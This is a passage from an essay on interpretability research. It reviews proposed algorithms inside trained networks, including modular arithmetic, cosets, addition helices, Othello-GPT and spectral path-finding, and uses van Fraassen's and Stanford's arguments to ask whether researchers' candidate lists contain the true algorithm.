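Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reached a different conclusion about networks trained to combine shuffles of five or six objects. A coset can be the set of all shuffles that send one object to one place. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, then the combined shuffle moves object 1 to place 4, whatever happens to the other objects. Four such facts about different objects are enough to determine a shuffle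 of five. In this account, neurons check facts of this kind, and the network does not need to multiply matrices.

The two groups of researchers could disagree about similar networks because much of the evidence fits both accounts. A function that checks where one object goes can be written using very few representations, so a network that uses cosets will look sparse when a researcher analyses it in terms of representations, as the representation account predicts.

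*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure and proposes one that combines them. It tests this account with compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than checking every input. An explanation that leaves out important structure gives a weak guarantee. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the explanation. This test is stricter than fitting a formula, and it identifies networks that still need another candidate algorithm.

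### Addition in language models

The two paths Claude uses for 36 + 59 suggest that a language model can add without carrying or looking up the answer. Researchers studying other models have proposed two more explanations of how models add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found periodic patterns in how language models represent numbers, so they fitted a shape with both a straight and a periodic part. For a number a it uses

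a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers fitted a helix with several periods to the models' activations for numbers. To test the fit, they replaced the activations for a number with the matching point on the helix. This preserved more of the model's ability to add than other fits with the same number of parameters. They concluded that the models add two numbers by rotating their helices to obtain the helix for the sum, as in the Clock algorithm.

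For 27 + 64, the part with T = 10 represents each number as an angle, with 36° per unit. The angles for 27 and 64 are 252° and 144°. They add up to 396°, which is the same direction as 36°, so the answer ends in 1. The part with T = 100 gives 97.2° + 230.4° = 327.6°, which corresponds to 91. This calculation has no variable for the carry, which might explain why Sutter and colleagues could delete their supposed carry from Llama 3.1 with little effect.

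*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and others, 2024) traced arithmetic in several language models to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than to a single algorithm. One neuron may respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a number such as 10. Each raises the scores of the answers that match its rule. For 27 + 64, a neuron for answers from 85 to 99 and one for answers ending in 1 would both support 91. To test this, the researchers removed neurons whose rules matched a prompt, which reduced accuracy on that prompt more than removing other important neurons did.

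The accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 1 could detect the last digit from the T = 10 part of a helix. If so, the helix describes what the model stores and the rules describe how neurons use it. The main disagreement is whether the rules are parts of one rotation or a loose collection that happens to work. Settling this would require finding sums on which the two accounts predict different mistakes.

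### A board seen from the player's side

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, to find out whether it would keep track of the board anyway.

Li et al. trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They assumed that it would store each square as black, white or empty, and trained probes to read this from its activations. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong for only 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. When they used the nonlinear probe to alter the stored board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

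Neel Nanda suspected that colour was the wrong variable to probe for. The network predicts moves for both players, so whose disc is on a square may matter more to its predictions than the disc's colour. He trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns. Both worked well, but the direction that meant "black" on black's turns meant "white" on white's turns. The network stores each square as "mine", "theirs" or empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move.

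To see why the first linear probes failed, let u be 1 for my disc and −1 for theirs, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is

colour = u × t

An Othello disc's colour is the product of two variables, whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs" and whose turn it is, if each is coded as +1 or −1. A linear probe can add these variables but can't multiply them, so it can't read the colour. A probe with an extra layer can multiply them, which made a simple representation look complicated. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later showed that adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations changes the predicted moves as expected.

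A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported that many of the network's neurons help work out the board by following narrow rules, such as marking particular discs as flipped after one particular move when certain other squares are occupied. "Mine" and "theirs" can therefore be the right variables even if no short algorithm updates them.

### Shortest paths from a spectrum

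In *Spectral Journey* (2025), Cohen, Gromov, Yang and Tian trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 points. They reported that the transformers used a different algorithm from the one a computer scientist would probably suggest, breadth-first search, which explores all points one step away, then all points two steps away, and so on.

The candidate algorithm uses the line graph, which has one point for each connection in the original graph and joins two of these points if their connections share an end. The line graph's spectrum, a set of vectors calculated from the pattern of joins, gives each connection a position. Connections that are few steps apart tend to get nearby positions. For example, five points in a row have four connections, and the slowest-varying vector places them in the right order, at 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. To find a path, the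 algorithm can start at one point and repeatedly choose the connection whose position is closest to the goal.

The network's internal representation of the connections correlated with their positions in the spectrum, so the researchers investigated whether it uses these positions to choose its steps. They then wrote an approximate path-finding algorithm based on this idea, the Spectral Line Navigator. The algorithm finds good paths, so the idea works, but this doesn't show that the network chooses its steps the same way. Other sensible representations of a small graph would also place neighbouring connections near each other. A stronger test would be to swap the supposed positions between two graphs and predict the network's new path.

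### How surprising the surprises were

The cases differ in what was new:

| Task | Natural first guess | What researchers proposed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Add, then subtract p | Rotation | Known mathematics in an unexpected place |
| Modular addition with constant attention | Clock | Pizza | The algorithm |
| Modular addition, composite p | Chinese Remainder Theorem | An approximate version of it | A looser form of known mathematics |
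| Modular multiplication | A messy algorithm using all frequencies | Adding logarithms | The coordinates |
| Combining shuffles | Matrix representations | Cosets, then a combination | Known mathematics in an unexpected place |
| Addition in language models | Carrying or a table | Helices, or many simple rules | The variables, and perhaps the lack of one algorithm |
| Othello | Black and white | Mine and theirs | The variables |
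| Shortest paths | Breadth-first search | Steps through a spectrum | The algorithm, built from known mathematics |

In principle, researchers could have listed the Clock in advance, because its formulas are in trigonometry textbooks. A language-model agent that knows enough mathematics might propose similar ideas if asked for ten unusual ways to add. The Pizza would be harder to list because Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it. For Othello, changing the variables from colours to players was enough, and researchers could routinely try several descriptions of the same state.

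The number of cases is a poor guide to how common unexpected algorithms are. Five of the eight rows concern modular arithmetic or other groups, which researchers chose partly because earlier studies had found something interesting there. Those five should probably count as one or two discoveries. The networks were also mostly tiny, and language models learn from text that describes human methods, which may or may not make them more likely to use familiar algorithms.

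Published cases are also a biased sample, because surprising results are easier to publish than confirmations. Suppose researchers study 100 networks and 10 use an unexpected algorithm. If they publish 90% of the surprises and 30% of the rest, readers see 9 surprises among 36 papers, or 25% instead of 10%. Researchers do find expected algorithms too. The binary addition program that Michaud and colleagues extracted carries the way people do, and Huang and colleagues' copying program is the induction head that theorists had predicted.

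A fairer estimate would require choosing the networks in advance, writing down the expected algorithms, and reporting every result. Huang and colleagues came fairly close to this with their 28 tasks, but their method could only return programs written in its own language.

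## Judging whether the right candidate is on the list

A candidate that scores better than its rivals may still be wrong for two reasons. Another candidate on the list may fit just as well, which happens even in very small networks, as Méloux and others showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Or the right algorithm may not be on the list at all. Better swaps can solve the first problem, as they did for H1 and H2. Swaps help less with the second, because researchers choose them by finding inputs on which the listed candidates disagree, which they can't do for an algorithm nobody has written down.

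### The best of a bad lot

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* uses an example to show what is wrong with "inference to the best explanation", the rule that we should believe whichever available explanation accounts best for the evidence. Someone hears scratching and little footsteps in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but the cause is probably a mouse, which they didn't consider.

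The objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), who argued roughly as follows:

1. The rule can only select the best of the hypotheses that people have already formulated.
2. To believe a hypothesis, we must think it more likely to be true than not.
3. This makes sense for the best hypothesis in a set only if we already think the truth is probably in the set.
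4. Comparing the members of the set with each other gives us no reason to think so.

Without some other reason, the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". Van Fraassen considered several replies:

- People may have a talent for thinking of the right hypotheses, perhaps because of evolution. He answered that natural selection favours traits that helped in the past, which doesn't make our new theories likely to be true.
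- Scientists have to work with some theory, so they must choose the best one they have. But a forced choice reveals little about belief. A walker stranded on a mountain may jump over a crevasse only because staying the night would be just as deadly.
- Good explanations may be more likely to be true than bad ones. Van Fraassen replied that there are probably many theories nobody has formulated that explain the evidence equally well. They contradict each other, so most are false, and we know of nothing that makes ours special.

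He admitted he thought he knew what was wrong with the last of these arguments, but maintained that it works against people who accept the rule.

Peter Lipton tried to answer the objection by proposing that we compare a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén replies that a negation usually explains nothing. "Nobody broke in" does not explain a broken lock and overturned furniture, so the burglary would win automatically, as would any other explanation compared with its negation. Similarly, "this network does not run H1" predicts no particular output after a swap, so it has no IIA to compare with H1's.

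Lipton also argued that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background theories are mostly true, and that they would have such background theories only if they were good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén points out that scientists with false background theories can still rank theories correctly by the evidence, because evidence can mislead. Lipton's argument is weaker still for neural networks, because researchers know how a transformer works from people having designed it, and this knowledge doesn't show that they are good at guessing what a transformer has learned in training.

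Philosophers also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, takes the objection to assume that the truth is always more likely to be outside the lot than inside it. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, claim only that anyone who uses inference to the best explanation must give a reason to think that the truth is inside the lot (*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*). That seems a fair demand on a researcher who claims that a network runs a particular algorithm.

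Several philosophers would rather change the rule. Alan Musgrave wanted the best explanation to be good enough in absolute terms as well, but Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Although IIA is an absolute score, it doesn't solve this problem, since H1 can score 0.875 on a network that runs H3. In *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, Iranzo (2001) argues that justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals.

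Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows inference to the best explanation only when we have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually means late in an investigation. This is a useful standard for interpretability. A researcher who has tested one algorithm for addition hasn't met it, because a few more are easy to find in textbooks or by asking a language model. Dellsén suggests treating the best available explanation only as a working hypothesis for further research. Puyin and colleagues used candidates this way in their repair procedure.

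### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford makes a different argument, based on the history of science. *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) distinguishes it from the claim that every theory has rivals that fit all possible evidence. People can construct such rivals artificially, for instance by supposing that a demon fakes all our experiences, but doing so only brings back old philosophical puzzles. We could similarly add to H1 a variable that the network computes and never uses, but researchers needn't worry about that candidate.

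Stanford worries about serious alternatives that nobody has thought of. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which is only reliable if they have considered all the likely ones. In notes on Stanford's chapter "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives", Konstantinou (2022) traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether we could ever dare to assert that "no other hypothesis is imaginable". Stanford supports the worry by pointing out that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of later theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the theories they held.

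One of Stanford's examples is Darwin, who thought that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which gathered in the reproductive organs and built similar parts in the child. On this theory, the parent's features were a cause of the child's. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that both might be effects of the same inherited material. In his 2006 book, quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford concludes that our minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the space of serious possibilities for fundamental theories.

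A common reply is that parts of old theories often survive, so we can trust those parts and doubt the rest. Something like this happened with Othello-GPT, where researchers correctly concluded that the network tracks the board but were wrong that it stores the pieces as black or white.

The argument from history is harder to make for networks because interpretability is a young field. Researchers have missed algorithms before, as the Pizza and the Othello board show, but we can't tell from those cases how often it happens. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Darwin, who could not see inside a cell in much detail. They know every weight of the network and lack only a short description of it. Several short descriptions can be right at once, since a valid coarsening of a correct model is also correct. "The right candidate" therefore has to mean right at a chosen level of detail.

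### What a missing candidate does to confidence

Say a researcher has two candidates, A and B, and considers them equally likely. Then the researcher runs some swaps. The results have a probability of 0.6 if the network runs A and 0.02 if it runs B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.30 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.97

The calculation assumes that the network must run A or B. To drop this assumption, add a catch-all hypothesis, which is the statement that none of the listed candidates is right. Give it a probability of 0.3 before the swaps, and split the rest equally, so that A and B start at 0.35 each. The results now depend on how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true:

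| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all | A | B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

A is 30 times as likely as B in every row, so the swaps show that A is the better candidate, but the probability that A is right could still be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.97. To find the correct row, the researcher would have to work out how probable the results are under every unlisted algorithm, then average those probabilities, weighting each by how plausible the algorithm is. Nobody can do this, because the list already includes every algorithm the researcher could think of.

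The starting value of 0.3 is also a guess. If it were 0.1, A couldn't fall below 0.71, so evidence about how often researchers miss the right algorithm would be valuable.

More swaps count against the catch-all only if they produce results that few algorithms would produce. Suppose a second, independent set of swaps has the same probabilities as the first. If an unlisted algorithm would produce each set with a probability of 0.6, A stays at about 0.54. If that probability is 0.1, A rises from 0.85 to 0.98. In the belief-tracking experiment, for example, the candidate correctly predicted the answer "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. An output that doesn't change after a swap is much weaker evidence, since many algorithms predict that.

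The two sets of swaps may also be less independent than they look. The 0.1 may arise because a tenth of the unlisted algorithms, weighted by plausibility, are certain to produce both sets of results, while the others never do. In that case the second set rules out none of that tenth, and A falls to 0.81. To rule out such algorithms, a researcher has to vary the type of test, not just the number of swaps.

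### Where each list stops

Each way of finding candidates makes some algorithms easy to find and others impossible:

| Source of candidates | What limits the list | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Methods and concepts that people already know | The Pizza, for modular addition |
| Behaviour | Differences that show up in outputs | H1 and H2, which give the same answers |
| Dictionaries and attribution graphs | Features the dictionary separates and people can label | How Claude matched a date to an event |
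| Repair | Properties of inputs that a classifier can use or a person can recognise | Why questions about the middle of a list fail |
| Program extraction | A library of operations and types of variable | Shares, which MIPS has no way to store |
| Learned latents | The number of latents, and assumptions about connections | Networks without anchors |
| Language-model agents | Mostly published ideas, which the model may also have memorised | Algorithms unlike any that people have described |

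Combining sources helps because their gaps differ, but some gaps overlap. People choose the task, write the library, label the features and produce the text that agents learn from, so most of these methods could miss an algorithm that people would find strange.

Joshi and colleagues add that the available experiments limit what researchers can find. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In a network, if two properties always change together in the inputs, comparing those inputs can't show whether the network stores one variable or two. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report which explanations their experiments can't distinguish, instead of presenting one as the answer.

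When the space of algorithms is small enough, a researcher can simply list everything in it. Take the toy formula and assume that some place in the network holds a single yes-or-no variable that depends only on o1, o2 and o3. There are eight possible inputs and 127 ways to divide them into two groups, one for each value of the variable. We also need a rule for the output when a swap gives the variable the wrong value for its input. This takes a yes or a no for each of the eight inputs, so there are 256 possible rules, and altogether

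127 × 256 = 32,512 candidates

The list includes o4 from H1, d from H3, and a and b from H2, each taken alone. A computer can work out what each candidate predicts for all 64 pairs of base and source. No two candidates make the same predictions, except among the 127 in which the variable has no influence. If the network behaved perfectly consistently, swaps on every pair would identify the right candidate even if the researcher hadn't thought of H3.

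The list is complete only under those assumptions. It leaves out variables with three values and algorithms that use the tokens in ways that o1, o2 and o3 don't capture. Two yes-or-no variables, neither depending on the other, already give more than 130 billion candidates, so exhaustive lists are practical only for small parts of a computation. In those parts, they could still prevent the mistake of stopping at H1 and H2.

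### Do people have the words?

Researchers disagree about how much relying on human concepts matters. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that we can't understand AI systems using only the words we already have. They recommend inventing new words for human concepts we want to teach machines and for machine concepts we need to learn. If they are right, a list of candidate algorithms built from familiar concepts will often lack the right variables, however long it is.

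Joshi and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. They compare interpreting a network to meeting people whose language no outsider knows. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature or discomfort, or it might be a metaphor, and we can't always tell which by watching the speaker's behaviour.

The opposing view is that training favours simple algorithms, which people are likely to recognise. The best evidence for it is that Huang and colleagues extracted short, often familiar programs from networks that could handle inputs longer than any in their training. Such networks can't rely on memorised cases, so it makes sense that they would learn a general rule.

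However, simple algorithms aren't always familiar. The Clock takes three lines to state, yet researchers found it only after seeing periodic patterns in the weights. An algorithm can also be short in one description and long in another. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar argument for preferring simple theories, which he thought were more likely to be true if the universe is simple. Van Fraassen replied that a part of something simple can look very complicated by itself. For example, the living descendants of the medieval writer Geoffrey of Monmouth are easy to define, but very hard to pick out by address and blood type. Modular multiplication likewise looked messy until researchers ordered the numbers by their logarithms.

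The successes may also be a biased sample. Van Fraassen imagines a frog that notices small moving objects but hardly anything that keeps still. The frog's success at catching flies is no guide to how many motionless animals are around it. In the same way, researchers who can only recognise familiar algorithms will find familiar algorithms. Huang and colleagues reduced this bias by also counting failures, although a failed extraction may only mean that the library lacks the right operation.

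Small networks trained on tasks with clear rules probably use algorithms that people can understand, though they can't always predict them. There is much less evidence about large language models, which have to handle many tasks that have no clear rules.

A researcher can also test a variable they have no word for, because causal abstraction tests values and rules, not names. They could call a learned latent Z1, write down how it affects the output, and run the swaps. But Z1 may have no definition except "whatever these activations contain". If the researcher can't compute Z1 from the input without running the network, the candidate explains only what happens after Z1, not how the network computes Z1 from the input.

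### Checks on a list

Unless the space of possible algorithms is small, no check can show that a list of candidates is complete. But several checks can give evidence that the right algorithm is on the list, or show that it is missing.

The easiest check is to look for a pattern among the swaps where the best candidate fails, as in the repair procedure. This doesn't help if a misleading candidate scores perfectly, as the one about word entailment in BERT did.

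A better way to look for missing variables is to swap all the activations that shouldn't matter if the candidate is right. Suppose a layer holds o3 and o4, but the candidate lists only o3. With (0,0,0) as the base and (1,1,0) as the source, o3 is false in both. If nothing else in the layer mattered, replacing all the layer's activations with those from the source would leave the answer False. The answer becomes True, so the list is incomplete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a general test of this kind in 2022 and called it causal scrubbing. The test can show that something is missing, but a person still has to work out what. It can also miss a variable if its value never differs between the chosen inputs.

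Testing a candidate on held-out swaps, whose inputs weren't used to build the candidate or the alignment, shows whether its score came from fitting the sample. It can also reveal that the network runs an algorithm that isn't on the list. If the network runs H3, H1 fails on 8 of the 64 pairs, so 23 random held-out swaps have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A failure is convincing evidence against H1 only if the network would match the right candidate perfectly. In a noisy network where even the right candidate scores 0.88, H1 would look as good as any candidate could. A researcher should therefore estimate the best achievable score before interpreting an imperfect one, for instance from the network's accuracy without swaps. Held-out swaps also can't reveal a different method that the network uses only on kinds of input they don't include, as Claude might for small sums.

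Independent teams are useful because they may think of different algorithms. The disagreement about groups of shuffles, for instance, showed that neither team's list had been long enough. Researchers could estimate how many candidates are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 8 candidates, another lists 6 without seeing the first list, and 4 candidates are on both. If every candidate were equally easy to think of, there would be about 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 in total. The teams have 10 between them, so about two are missing. This estimate is probably too low, since people with the same training tend to think of the same candidates and miss the same ones.

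Agreement between methods is useful evidence only to the extent that the methods are independent. If an agent remembers a paper, its agreement with that paper isn't independent confirmation. The scoring can also hide a new idea. In the evaluation by Haklay and colleagues, the judge chose among published descriptions and had no "none of these" option. An agent that discovered an unlisted mechanism would have received credit for the nearest published one or lost the point, and the score would not have revealed the discovery in either case.

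To measure how often a search misses the right algorithm, researchers can plant algorithms in networks and see whether other people find them. They could have a computer generate strange programs and turn these into realistic networks like those in InterpBench. They could also restrict the architecture so that the network can't use the familiar algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues did with constant attention. If a team then recovers 14 of 20 planted algorithms, it has missed 30%, which would be a reasonable starting value for the catch-all. With only 20 networks, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The rate could also be different for ordinary networks, because the program generator is limited to its own library of operations too, and training may produce algorithms that it never would.

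Researchers should report the candidates that failed. Dellsén gives an example of a source that proposes one hypothesis after another, all of which turn out to be false except the latest, which nobody has refuted yet. The source's record is a reason to doubt the latest one too. If a paper presents only the candidate that succeeded, readers can't see the failures that came before it.

Failures also raise the probability of the catch-all directly. Suppose that in the earlier example the swap results had a probability of 0.02 under both A and B, and 0.1 under the catch-all. The catch-all would rise from 0.3 to 0.68, and it would make sense to look for new candidates instead of choosing between A and B. A published list of failures would also let other researchers see which kinds of algorithm nobody has tried.
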